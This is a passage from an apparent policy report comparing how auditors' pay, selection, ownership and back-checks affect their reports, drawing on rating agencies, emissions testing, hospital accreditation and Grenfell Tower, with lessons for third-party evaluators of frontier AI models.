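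She measures what towns did with their money, which is only indirect evidence about the honesty of the auditors' reports, especially as these auditors also advise the town during the year. Besides taking the choice of auditor away from the mayor, the draw brought in almost 14,000 new auditors, cut local ties and ended the hope of reappointment. The new auditors can't fully explain the improvement in town finances, because the law allowed only experienced municipal auditors in larger towns, and finances improved there as well. The gains came mostly from towns whose newly drawn auditor lived at least an hour away. They were also larger where the last auditor chosen under the old system had been in a first term, and so could still hope for reappointment.

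### Who pays the rating agency

Credit rating is the case in which economists have argued longest about who pays. A rating agency gives a bond a letter grade for how likely the borrower, or issuer, is to repay it. A better grade lets the issuer borrow more cheaply. Investors used to pay for these grades, but under the issuer-pays model, which now dominates, the issuer pays for the grade on its own bond.

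Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974, decades before Moody's became a listed company in its own right. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' grades for the same corporate bonds, issued from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its grades were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its grades rose until the difference disappeared. Because S&P's grades are measured against Moody's, a general improvement in the bond market can't explain the rise.

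S&P's grades rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this saved an issuer about a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its grades only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade because their credit was weaker.

A higher grade is not necessarily a lenient one, though, because S&P might have been too harsh when investors paid. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), a reply to Jiang and colleagues, argues that a contract with the issuer gives the agency better access to private information. It reports that once issuers were paying, agencies became more accurate and timely in predicting default, relative to investor-paid rivals. The more optimistic grades also went to companies that later made larger profits.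 Grades could have become both more lenient and better informed. But better information alone doesn't easily explain why S&P's grades rose only where its fees or the issuer's need were greatest, unless those were also the bonds it had the most to learn about.

Later comparisons between agencies are inconclusive. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Of these three, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. The payment model alone evidently doesn't determine how good a rating is. These comparisons also don't separate the payer's influence from other differences between the agencies, such as staff, size and ownership.

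Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that how much money is at stake matters more than whether a rating agency is labelled issuer-paid or investor-paid. Strobl and Xia (2011) found that the difference between an issuer-paid and an investor-paid agency grew when the issuer-paid one probably had more business to lose. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within a single agency, and so under the same owner. The team that monitored complex securities after the sale judged them more accurately than the team that rated them and dealt with the business side.

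Investors also have a stake in ratings, since someone who already holds a bond doesn't want it downgraded. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants in one study leaned towards their investor client's position when they rated a company, but less so if the company's own investors were sophisticated. Changing who pays may therefore change the direction of the bias instead of removing it. The same would be true of an AI evaluator that works for an insurer, or for a ministry that has already chosen a supplier.

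### Who pays, trains and returns in factory audits

Clothing brands and other companies that buy from factories abroad often have an outside firm check working conditions there. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. One large auditing company did all of them, so ownership did not vary between audits.

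Short and colleagues found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid than when the buyer did. Buyers have a reason to want to know about violations early, since the public may blame them for what happens at their suppliers. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,100 workers, most of the criticism fell on the global retailers that had bought from the factories inside. But buyers may also be more willing to pay for audits of factories they already suspect, and those audits would find more violations because there were more to find. The study had no back-checks to separate the two explanations.

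Audit teams also reported fewer violations when a member had been to the factory before, when they had less experience or training, and when they were all male. Training and experience have little to do with conflicts of interest, so an independent auditor who lacks them can still miss violations. Managers told Short and colleagues that experienced auditors learn, for example, how to detect child labour even when no children are present on the day of the audit. A contract that specifies who will do the work, not just which firm, can therefore improve a report without changing anyone's incentives.

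A good standard doesn't guarantee a good audit either. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan under a working-conditions standard written by a respected non-profit. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows.

### Rotation and consulting

Returning auditors might find less because they have become friendly with the managers, or because they look again at whatever they noticed last time. Rotation could address both problems, but it did not prevent widespread false reporting in Gujarat. The old rules there limited a firm to three years in a row at the same plant, but auditors still filed false reports because the plant also chose the next firm. An auditor in its last permitted year cannot hope for that plant's business the next year, but it still wants a reputation that will attract other clients.

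Rotation also loses what an auditor has learned about a client. Duflo and colleagues think that financial auditors, who need time to learn a company's books, may do better with appointments longer than a year, as long as someone other than the company appoints them. Vannutelli argues that compulsory rotation works if combined with random assignment and a large pool of auditors.

Selling other services to the auditee is a separate worry. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in late 2001 after hiding large debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also been selling it consulting. An auditor in that position risks losing consulting income as well as its audit fee if it offends the company, which makes R larger in the reporting condition.

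The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, together with later rules, restricted the other services that an auditor may sell to a company whose accounts it audits. The act also put the auditors of public companies under a private non-profit corporation that decides who may audit, investigates them and sets fines. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued for making companies change audit firms regularly, but as Duflo and colleagues note, Congress did not adopt this. The act makes the lead partner on an audit rotate but lets the firm stay, although a footnote in Vannutelli's paper describes the reforms as including rotation of audit firms. Vannutelli also writes that the high concentration of the American audit market has limited what the rotation and time limits achieved. If only a handful of firms can audit a giant company, its new auditor will come from that same handful.

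Short and colleagues cite Pierce and Toffel (2013) as finding that inspectors with lucrative chances to sell other services are more lax. They also cite work that found the same of inspectors who face more competition, such as vehicle testers.

### Which terms have the best evidence behind them

The table ranks the terms by how convincingly researchers have isolated their effect, which may differ from how large the effect is.

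| Term | Best evidence | Why it is not stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery, pooled fee and back-checks together | Randomised experiment in Gujarat, with some firms working under both sets of terms | The parts can't be separated |
| Selection by lot alone | Italian reform that reached towns at different times | It shows how towns managed their money, not whether reports were true |
| Pay for accuracy | Jump in reported pollution when the bonus began in Gujarat | Not randomised, and impossible without back-checks |
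| Back-checks alone | More accurate reports from firms with a recent back-check | The researchers themselves call it tentative |
| Who pays | S&P's switch in 1974, and the factory audits | Higher ratings may be better informed, and buyers may pay for audits where they expect trouble |
| Rotation | Fewer violations reported by returning factory auditors | Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports |
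| Limits on consulting | Laxer inspectors where there is more to sell, and the Enron case | An association and a scandal, with no test of a ban |

Payment affects what auditors report less than most people expect. There is better evidence for the influence of who chooses the auditor and whether anyone checks the work. The effects of payment and choice are hard to separate because the party that pays usually chooses as well. In Italy, though, the finances of audited bodies improved when the way auditors were chosen changed and the payment rules didn't.

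The table omits access, publication rights and liability, the terms in dispute in AI, because none of these studies varied them. In Gujarat, auditors in both groups could enter the plant and take samples, and the regulator received every report. METR takes no fee but depends on Anthropic for access, so pooled funding would change little for it. No experiment has tested whether the threat of losing access makes an evaluator more lenient.

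### Where contract terms stop working

A back-check requires a measurement or standard that a second auditor can apply. In Gujarat, the college's staff could put the same kind of instrument in the same chimney ten days later. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, surveyed audit systems in fields from nursing homes to children's toys and found that nearly all had specific standards defining what the auditor should look at. They warned that audits of algorithms might lack them. Four years later, some of what evaluators do is easy to repeat, such as running a fixed set of questions through a model, but other parts depend on judgement. For example, a second reviewer might reasonably have disagreed with METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report, and no measurement could have settled the disagreement.

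A disagreement between two AI evaluators also reveals much less than a disagreement between two pollution readings. Suppose that a back-check turns up a fault in a model's safeguards that the first report left out. The first evaluator may have hidden the fault or honestly missed it. As an invented example, say that honest evaluators miss any given fault 70% of the time, because there are countless ways to attack a model, and that a dishonest one always leaves it out. If the client began with a 20% suspicion that its evaluator was dishonest, the discovery raises the suspicion only to 26%:

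0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.26

Now suppose that the client is a pollution regulator, and that an honest auditor's reading would be this far out only 5% of the time. The same discovery raises its suspicion to 83%:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83

The AI evaluator's client would need about nine independent omissions of this kind to be equally sure. A penalty after the first one would mostly punish honest evaluators, and a bonus for matching the back-check would reward luck. In Gujarat, comparisons could be averaged over many plants and nine pollutants. Few developers build the most capable AI models, and they change them every few months, so collecting enough comparisons would take a long time.

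Sometimes the standard test that everyone uses is flawed. The US standards agency, NIST, tested facial recognition software for years without measuring whether it worked equally well for different groups. According to Raji and colleagues, this changed only after outsiders carried out an audit called Gender Shades. Asian and African American people turned out to be up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men. A back-check that repeated NIST's earlier procedure would have confirmed its results and missed this disparity. NIST is a public body with no client fees to lose, so neither better contract terms nor a different owner would have helped much unless someone had thought to compare groups.

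Drawing auditors by lot requires enough qualified auditors to draw from. Italy had over 150,000 registered accountants who could serve, and 42 firms worked in the Gujarat audit market in the first year. Frontier AI has a few hundred full-time auditors at most, and a lottery might assign a team of biological weapons experts to test a model's hacking skills. Vannutelli found that drawn auditors improved a town's finances more when they had more expertise, and she suggests that there may be a trade-off between bias and information. A friend chosen by the mayor is biased but may know the town. Similarly, an evaluator that has worked with a developer for three years has probably learned things about its systems that would take a newcomer months to find.

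Contract terms can also be reversed or weakened unless someone defends them. Large Italian municipalities won back the right to appoint the head of their audit committee in December 2019, seven years after the random draw of auditors began. The Gujarat experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. The back-checkers were engineering colleges, which never audited the plants in the sample and so had no clients there to please. Congress gave the similar job of overseeing America's auditors to a non-profit. In both cases the designers used contract terms to discipline private firms, but did not leave the final check to another private firm competing for the same work.

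## Do public, non-profit and for-profit inspectors reach different findings?

A fair test of ownership would send public, non-profit and for-profit inspectors to the same sites on the same terms and compare their reports. Inspection systems rarely allow this because the terms tend to vary with the type of owner. In their survey of audit systems, Raji and colleagues observed that the choice between a public agency and a private auditor typically also determines whether the auditee pays. If public inspectors turn out to be stricter, the reason may be that they work for the state or that they don't depend on the auditee for income.

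Public inspectors also tend to go to different places. Raji and colleagues observe that public agencies, which are short of staff, more often start from a complaint or a sign of risk. An inspector who only visits after complaints will find more faults per visit than one who visits everybody, even if the two are equally strict. Governments may also give public inspectors the harder jobs. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine American audit regimes, in fields such as aviation, telecommunications and medical software. Public bodies were more involved where outsiders could suffer serious harm, where risks were uncertain, and where information was sensitive or compliance was expensive to verify. Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI. But they studied which arrangements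 governments had chosen, and did not measure whether the audits worked.

Four trades come closer to a fair test, because inspectors with different owners or different customers do similar work in the same country.

| Trade | Inspectors compared | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emissions tests, New York | Garages open to the public, and stations that test only their owner's vehicles | The motorist, or the fleet's owner | The motorist, or the fleet's owner |
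| Hospital inspection, United States | Private accreditors and state agencies | The hospital, except when the federal government orders a re-inspection | The hospital, or government |
| Research ethics review, United States | Commercial boards and university boards | The sponsor of the research, or the university | The sponsor, or the university |
| Building control, England | Private inspectors and council inspectors | The developer, for most buildings | The developer |

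### Vehicle emissions tests

The US Environmental Protection Agency requires many states to test cars for excess pollution. Some states run their own testing stations, but most license private garages. The state wants to know which cars pollute, but the motorist picks the garage and pays for the test, and usually just wants to pass.

Motorists can reward a lenient garage by coming back. Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, studied individual tests in California and found that customers generally could give garages and their inspectors a reason to help them pass. An earlier version of that paper, *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, found that motorists were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed them than to one that had failed them. If an independent garage failed one more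 car a month over the long run, it lost 5.6 inspections a month on average. Service stations and new-car dealers lost fewer, so the incentive to be lenient varied even among private businesses.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyses 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 New York stations from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the test fee at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, but a garage that loses a customer can also lose their repairs and servicing, which can cost over $2,000 a year for a typical large car. Stations could not compete on price, so they could only compete on service, and most customers cared mainly about passing.

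About 93% of cars passed and 7% failed. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised a similar car's chance of passing by a little under 0.1 percentage points, which is enough to pass roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

Competition might raise pass rates through better repairs as well as through cheating. Bennett and colleagues could separate the two because of how the test works. Inspectors read the results from the car's own computer. A mechanic can erase a stored fault, but this also resets several "readiness indicators", which come back on only after the car has been driven for a while. Inspectors may accept two unset indicators on cars from model year 2000 or earlier but only one on newer cars, so it is harder to pass a newer car by erasing its faults. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on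 the newer ones, whereas better repairs should have raised the pass rates of both.

Leniency seems to come from the garage's policy more than the inspector's habits. Most inspectors earn an hourly wage, and undercover investigations have rarely caught them taking bribes. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier research showing that inspectors who change jobs adopt the pass rate of their new garage. This is evidence against the idea that an auditor can secure honest reports by hiring people who care about the mission.

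Garages in their first year of business responded to competition from a nearby rival about four times as strongly as established ones, perhaps because they were desperate for customers. About 40% of new garages closed within a year.

New York also had 442 fleet stations, which tested only their owners' vehicles. The owners included city governments, universities, electricity companies and the telephone company Verizon. Where no other station was nearby, the pass rate at fleet stations was about 4.3 percentage points lower than at garages open to the public, after allowing for mileage, age, model and neighbourhood. Fleet stations also did not become more lenient when rivals were nearby.

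Verizon, which is owned by investors, ran 95 of the fleet stations, about a fifth of the total, so the stricter results at fleet stations don't clearly show that public and non-profit inspectors are stricter than companies. Bennett and colleagues treat all fleet stations as one group because their customers cannot leave. A fleet station is even less independent than a garage, since it inspects its owner's vehicles. Fleet stations were stricter anyway, which suggests that competing for customers can weaken inspections more than inspecting one's own vehicles does. A large owner also has more to lose from a fraud case than it would save by leaving a van unrepaired.

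The size of the gap fits other evidence. If open garages fail 7% of cars and fleet stations would fail about 11.3% of the same cars, then open garages pass about 38% of the cars that should fail (4.3 divided by 11.3). Bennett and colleagues cite studies from California, Mexico and New York that put the figure between 20% and 50%. But the comparison rests on only about 133,000 fleet tests, and a police car probably gets harder use than a family car with the same mileage. Fleet pass rates were also about 0.8 points lower for each extra station nearby. Fleet stations weren't competing with those stations, so fleets in areas with more stations must differ in some other way that the data doesn't capture.

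This evidence doesn't show how state-run stations would behave, because private firms did all the public testing in New York. People have argued since the 1970s that government stations would have less reason to cheat, while private ones would be cheaper and more convenient. Regulators have sometimes settled the argument by changing the test. Regulators told Bennett and colleagues that the Environmental Protection Agency let Missouri hand its testing to private garages mainly on condition that the state adopted the computer-based test, which leaves inspectors less discretion. This fits Hart and colleagues' theory of contracting, in which ownership matters less when a contract can specify the quality of the work. In New York, competition no longer had a measurable effect once the rules allowed only one unset indicator instead of two.

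Stricter standards do less without a harder test. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (2012) found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately, too quickly for genuine repairs to explain it. Enforcement did not remove the problem either. In 2010, New York's motor vehicle department carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Fewer than one station in fifty lost its licence even temporarily, a weak threat compared with the prospect of losing customers every month.

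### Hospital accreditors and state inspectors

American hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older people, must meet federal safety conditions. A hospital can show that it meets them by having a state agency inspect it or by paying a government-approved private organisation to accredit it. The largest accreditor, the non-profit Joint Commission, accredited 2,922 of the roughly 3,500 privately accredited hospitals in 2021, and three other organisations accredited the rest. A hospital that dislikes its accreditor can switch to another or return to state inspection.

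The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, used to check the accreditors' inspections. Within 60 days of an accreditor's full inspection, state inspectors inspected a sample of the same providers without seeing the accreditor's findings. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) gives the results for the last two years of these checks. The table shows fiscal year 2019 because the pandemic interrupted the 2020 checks.

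| Type of provider | Re-inspected | State found a serious fault | Accreditor had missed at least one of these faults | "Disparity rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% |
| Small rural hospitals | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% |

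CMS calculates its disparity rate by dividing the number of providers where the accreditor missed a serious fault by the number re-inspected. This makes accreditors look far better at inspecting home health agencies (8%) than hospitals (42%), because state inspectors found serious faults at only eight home health agencies, which mostly work in patients' homes and have few buildings to inspect. Accreditors had missed a serious fault at seven of those eight. Across all six provider types, accreditors had missed at least one serious fault at 93 of the 107 providers (87%) where the state found any. The partial figures for 2020 are similar, and show that accreditors missed a serious fault at 18 of 19 faulty hospitals.

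Counting the providers where an accreditor missed a serious fault exaggerates the problem, since it includes accreditors that found four serious faults out of five. Counting faults makes the problem look smaller. In 2019, the four kinds of fault that state inspectors cited most often at hospitals were in the physical environment, infection control, patients' rights and governance. They cited these 99 times, and accreditors had missed 52 of them, about half.

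CMS's figures do not by themselves show that public inspectors are better than non-profit ones, because CMS counts the faults that only state inspectors found but not those that only accreditors found. Suppose a hospital has ten serious faults and two equally good inspectors each find five of them at random. On average, each will miss half of what the other found, so if one is treated as the standard, the other will appear to have a miss rate of 50%. Accreditors who find about half of all serious faults would produce the numbers CMS reports, whether state inspectors find half of the faults or nearly all of them. Some hospitals may also have deteriorated, or fixed faults, in the weeks between the two visits.

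Accreditors' poor skills might explain part of the gap. Fire safety has for years been the largest source of disagreement about faults in buildings, and CMS believes that accreditors have struggled with the edition of the fire code it adopted. But in 2019, accreditors also missed serious health and safety faults unrelated to the building at 30% of the hospitals re-inspected, compared with 24% for faults in the building.

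CMS reports other evidence that looks more like leniency. When its staff read accreditors' reports, they sometimes found that the accreditor had described a serious problem but graded it as a lesser one. The grade matters because an accreditor must refuse a new applicant that has a serious problem. This kind of leniency doesn't show up in the disparity rate, since an accreditor that grades a problem too low still counts as having found it.

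Accreditors seldom refused hospitals. In fiscal year 2021, the Joint Commission carried out 913 hospital inspections and refused accreditation 4 times. DNV, part of a Norwegian certification group, refused 13 times in 167 inspections. DNV's higher refusal rate does not show that it was stricter, because a larger share of its inspections were of new applicants, to which the rule on refusals applies. Back-checks by state inspectors do not suggest that DNV found more problems either. They found problems the Joint Commission had missed at 37 of 88 hospitals in 2019 and 10 of 26 in 2020. They found problems DNV had missed at 3 of 7 hospitals in 2019 and 6 of 9 in 2020, which are too few for a firm comparison.

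The Joint Commission is a non-profit, but it depends on fees from the hospitals that choose it. It therefore differs from a state agency in who owns it, who pays it and who chooses it. To isolate the effect of ownership, CMS would need to assign hospitals at random to accreditors and state agencies and pay both from the same fund. It has never had a reason to do so, because it regards private accreditation as an option that hospitals may legitimately choose.

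CMS also gave accreditors little incentive to inspect accurately. It scored them on how promptly they notified hospitals, whether their letters contained the required information, and whether their schedules were correct. Accreditors averaged above 90% on most of these measures, so CMS dropped them. In 2020 it acknowledged that the measures were administrative and did not assess how well accreditors inspected. When a state inspector found a serious fault at an accredited hospital, CMS put the hospital under the state's supervision until it complied. The immediate penalty therefore fell on the hospital rather than on the accreditor that had missed the fault. In Gujarat, by contrast, the auditors' pay depended on the back-checks.

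Since then CMS has changed the check itself. In a pilot that began in 2018, observers accompanied the accreditor's inspectors and scored their work instead of sending a second team afterwards. CMS paused the pilot in 2019 and resumed a revised version in the fiscal year 2024. Observation has the advantage of showing how an inspector works, and it removes the 60-day gap. But inspectors who know that someone is watching will probably be more careful than usual, so a good score may say little about the other inspections. (Back-checks covered only about 7% of accreditors' hospital inspections in 2019, so inspectors could already expect nobody to follow them most of the time.)

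Public inspectors have weaknesses too, and cannot always give a hospital or developer a quick answer. CMS tells state agencies to give low priority to first inspections of new facilities that could use an accreditor instead, and more facilities have gone to accreditors partly to get into Medicare faster. CMS suspended routine re-inspections in March 2020 so that inspectors could deal with the pandemic, and carried out none in fiscal year 2021.

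### Do patients fare better under one kind of inspector?

If state inspectors catch more serious faults, patients in the hospitals they inspect might be safer. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had reviewed. Accredited hospitals did not have lower death rates. For 15 common conditions, slightly fewer of their patients were readmitted within 30 days (Commins, 2018, *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers*). Patients at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than patients at hospitals with other accreditors.

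Ashish Jha, who co-wrote the study, told reporters that big, wealthy hospitals are more likely to have private accreditation from the Joint Commission, according to the Advisory Board (2018), a health-care research firm. He found the small difference between the two groups worrying, because people had put a lot of faith and money into accreditation. If richer hospitals should have better results anyway, an equal death rate could mean that accreditation was doing slightly worse than state review. It could equally mean that neither kind of inspection has much effect on how many patients die.

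In a column for the American College of Surgeons, the surgeon Carlos Pellegrini (2019) objected that Lam and colleagues had measured the wrong things. He argued that accreditation will not improve every aspect of care, so researchers should look at the outcomes it is designed to improve. He cited 170 published articles with statistical analysis, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification, 22 were neutral, 9 were mixed and 4 were negative. The objection is reasonable, since a fire inspection can be excellent without changing how many heart patients survive. But the count doesn't show whether private accreditors are better than state inspectors, because accreditation can look better than no accreditation and still be no better than a state inspection. The count may also leave out studies that found no effect, since journals and researchers may be less interested in them.

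Comparing accreditors gives much the same result. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and by DNV. Fewer heart failure patients died in the Joint Commission's hospitals, but most other measures showed no significant difference. The study did not account for when each hospital joined its accreditor, so some of the results may date from before the hospital joined.

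State inspectors found many faults that hospital-paid accreditors had missed, yet patients did about as well under either system. These findings are compatible because real faults may not affect death rates in a typical year. For example, a hospital whose fire doors don't close will have normal death rates if it hasn't had a fire. Ordinary outcomes are therefore a poor guide to how well an inspector catches the risks of rare disasters, which are also the main worry with advanced AI.

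### Research ethics boards

Before researchers in the United States test a drug on people, a committee called an institutional review board usually has to approve the study. Universities run most of these boards for their own researchers. Independent boards, many of them commercial, review studies for a fee. University boards therefore judge colleagues who may bring in large grants, and commercial boards judge customers who could take their next study to another board.

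Independent boards reviewed 48% of research on investigational drugs in 2021, up from 25% in 2012, according to a summary by the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences. Over the same period, mergers reduced the number of independent boards and left a few with a large share of the work. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that two large for-profit boards did much of the buying.

In *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023), Senator Elizabeth Warren's office argued that private equity firms' takeover of review boards had made conflicts of interest worse. Private equity owners usually hope to sell a company at a profit within a few years, so they might prefer faster and friendlier reviews. But mergers could also make boards stricter, because a board with few rivals has less reason to fear that a disappointed customer will leave. In New York,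 garages with fewer competitors were stricter. Nobody can say which effect is larger without comparing the boards' decisions.

There is almost no evidence for comparing the findings of public, non-profit and for-profit inspectors. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, counted about 2,300 boards in the country and found that federal agencies inspected few of them. One agency aimed to do three or four routine inspections a year. The two federal agencies that oversee the boards had not assessed how effectively they protect research participants, as Penn Medicine notes, and there is no standard measure for doing so.

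GAO recommended that the agencies look for ways to measure this. In October 2023 SACHRP, a federal advisory committee on research ethics, replied that the best short-term approach was to use existing, well-established standards. Using them would show whether a board follows proper procedures, such as keeping records and having qualified members, but not whether it had approved a study it should have stopped.

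Review boards would be easier to compare than garages or hospitals because they judge a written plan, which doesn't change between inspections. A regulator could send the same study plans, some with deliberate flaws, to twenty university boards and twenty commercial ones and count the flaws each board noticed. If the regulator also told half of the boards that the customer was likely to return with more work, it could separate the effect of ownership from the effect of expecting future fees. AI evaluators could take a similar test, with a model whose makers had planted faults in it.

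### Building control in England

On 14 June 2017, a fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. It spread across combustible cladding and insulation added during a recent refurbishment. The final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, published in September 2024, examined the organisations that should have prevented the disaster and criticised both public and private inspectors.

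Since the 1980s, English developers had been able to choose between the local council's building control department and a private "approved inspector". At Grenfell Tower, the council's department, which had no shareholders, inspected the work and missed the danger. The inquiry found that the department had not properly scrutinised the design or the choice of materials, and that the officer in charge was overworked and inadequately trained. It held that the council bore considerable responsibility for the dangerous state of the building.

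The inquiry also blamed competition. Approved inspectors have a commercial interest in winning and keeping customers, which conflicts with protecting the public. Councils compete with them for the same projects, and the inquiry concluded that this gave council departments a similar conflict. On this view, public ownership could not protect the council's judgement, because its department also had to attract business. However, the inquiry's findings about the officer's workload and training suggest a simpler cause, and we can't tell how much each contributed.

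The National House Building Council, one of the largest private inspectors, had no shareholders. The inquiry found that the Council had been unwilling to upset its customers and the wider industry by revealing how often high-rise buildings had combustible insulation.

The Building Research Establishment (BRE) was a government laboratory until 1997, when the government privatised it under the ownership of a charity. It earned part of its income by testing manufacturers' products. In 2014, the insulation maker Celotex had BRE test a wall containing its product. Fire-resistant boards in critical positions helped the wall to pass, but BRE's report didn't mention them. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that BRE had been complicit. The omission was a plain case of leniency, and the people who relied on the report included designers who never saw the wall.

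Privatisation did not start BRE's poor work on the fire safety of external walls, which the inquiry traced back to 1991, six years before BRE left government ownership. Government also failed as a client. It commissioned a series of fire tests on cladding in 2001, and one wall with the type of panel later used at Grenfell Tower burned violently. The government controlled the results and did not publish them or act on them.

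The council, the house-building body and BRE had no investors who could profit from careless work, and their cases don't fit the simple picture in which only profit-seeking owners cut corners. Like New York's garages, the house-building body and BRE had customers who wanted a pass and could go elsewhere.

The inquiry recommended that an independent panel consider whether people with a commercial interest should perform building control, and whether a national authority should take over all of it. The government accepted this recommendation in February 2025. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, a public regulator already has to approve building work on the tallest blocks of flats. The developer still pays for the regulator's time but can no longer choose another inspector.

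## What happened when audit firms and rating agencies changed owners?

When an auditor changes owners, researchers can compare its reports before and after. Its staff, customers and task mostly stay the same, so the effect of ownership is easier to isolate than when comparing, say, a council's building inspectors with a private firm's. But rules and markets change over time, so a good study also needs a second auditor that did the same work in the same years and kept its owner.

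### Moody's becomes a listed company

Dun & Bradstreet, a business information company, owned the rating agency Moody's from 1962 until 4 October 2000, when it spun Moody's off as a listed company and gave the shares to its own shareholders. Moody's closest rival, S&P, remained a division of the publisher McGraw-Hill. Issuers paid both agencies for ratings before and after the spin-off.

Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2013), in *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?*, compared the first ratings that Moody's and S&P gave to 8,505 new corporate bonds, issued from 1995 to 1999 and from 2001 to 2005. Each agency uses a scale of 21 steps, or notches. Before Moody's went public, it rated the average bond 0.30 notches lower than S&P did, and afterwards it rated the average bond 0.29 notches higher. That is a shift of 0.59 notches, or 0.85 after allowing for differences between bonds and issuers.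 S&P's ratings did not change measurably, so the shift came from Moody's. Kedia and colleagues estimate that even the smaller shift would cut the interest on an average $200 million bond by about $260,000 a year.

Moody's ratings rose most for the issuers it had the most reason to please. These included large and frequent issuers, companies that had just missed a higher grade from S&P, and companies in industries where Fitch, the third agency, was competing hardest. They also included banks and other big sellers of structured products (bundles of loans resold as bonds), which brought the agencies a lot of business.

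Kedia and colleagues tested whether Moody's higher ratings were better informed, as some economists argue S&P's ratings were after it began charging issuers. They compared the ratings with a market-based estimate of each issuer's default risk and with actual defaults over the next two years. Before Moody's went public, the issuers it rated higher than S&P did had a lower estimated risk, so Moody's was more accurate than S&P. Afterwards this advantage shrank, and the bonds that Moody's rated more favourably were no less likely to default.

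They also checked other explanations for the rise in Moody's ratings relative to S&P's. Moody's takes account of how much investors recover after a default, while S&P considers only the chance of default, so higher recoveries would have justified higher grades from Moody's alone. But recoveries barely changed, from about 48% before the flotation to 49% afterwards. Fitch expanded after 2000, but Moody's ratings also rose in industries where Fitch had gained little ground. The new chief executive had worked at Moody's since 1996. Dun & Bradstreet had already spun off several other businesses under pressure from investors, so the timing probably had little to do with conditions in the rating business. The shift also appears if one compares only 1999 with 2001, or only issuers that sold bonds in both periods.

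However, this is one event at one company, and Kedia and colleagues acknowledge that something else might have affected Moody's more than S&P. They also measure only the difference between the agencies, so both might have been too lenient.

Moody's flotation changed how directly investors rewarded its managers for profit. It isn't a comparison of a company with a charity or a public body, because Moody's was a for-profit business before and after. While Moody's was a division, it had only a diluted effect on its parent's share price. For 2001 and 2002, it judged its executives by growth in earnings per share, revenue and operating profit, and its chief executive's holding rose from about 178,000 shares to 396,000 in two years. In the reporting condition, these changes raised d, the weight that the people in control put on lost business.

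Strong financial incentives could have made Moody's stricter, since its reputation was also valuable. Kedia and colleagues found the opposite, and explain it with the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's theory that people with several tasks neglect the ones that are hard to measure. Revenue can be measured every quarter, but a bad rating may take years to discover. Former employees told the official American inquiry into the financial crisis that managers gave promotions and bonuses to compliant analysts and held back the rest. Raymond McDaniel, who became chief executive in 2005, told the inquiry that he had seen no particular change in the culture.

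### The shareholders' other investments

Listing also gave Moody's two large, long-term shareholders. From 2001 to 2010, Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway held 16.4% of the shares on average, and the asset manager Davis Selected Advisors held 6.9%. Both also invested in companies whose bonds Moody's rated.

Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, looked at 9,550 bonds issued in that period. Relative to S&P, Moody's rated the bonds of these investors' important holdings 0.47 notches higher than other bonds. When both agencies made the same downgrade to such a bond, Moody's took 71 days longer, but it was no slower or faster with upgrades. The favour grew with the size of the investor's stake in the issuer and how long the investor had held it, and it was greater for Berkshire's holdings than for Davis's.

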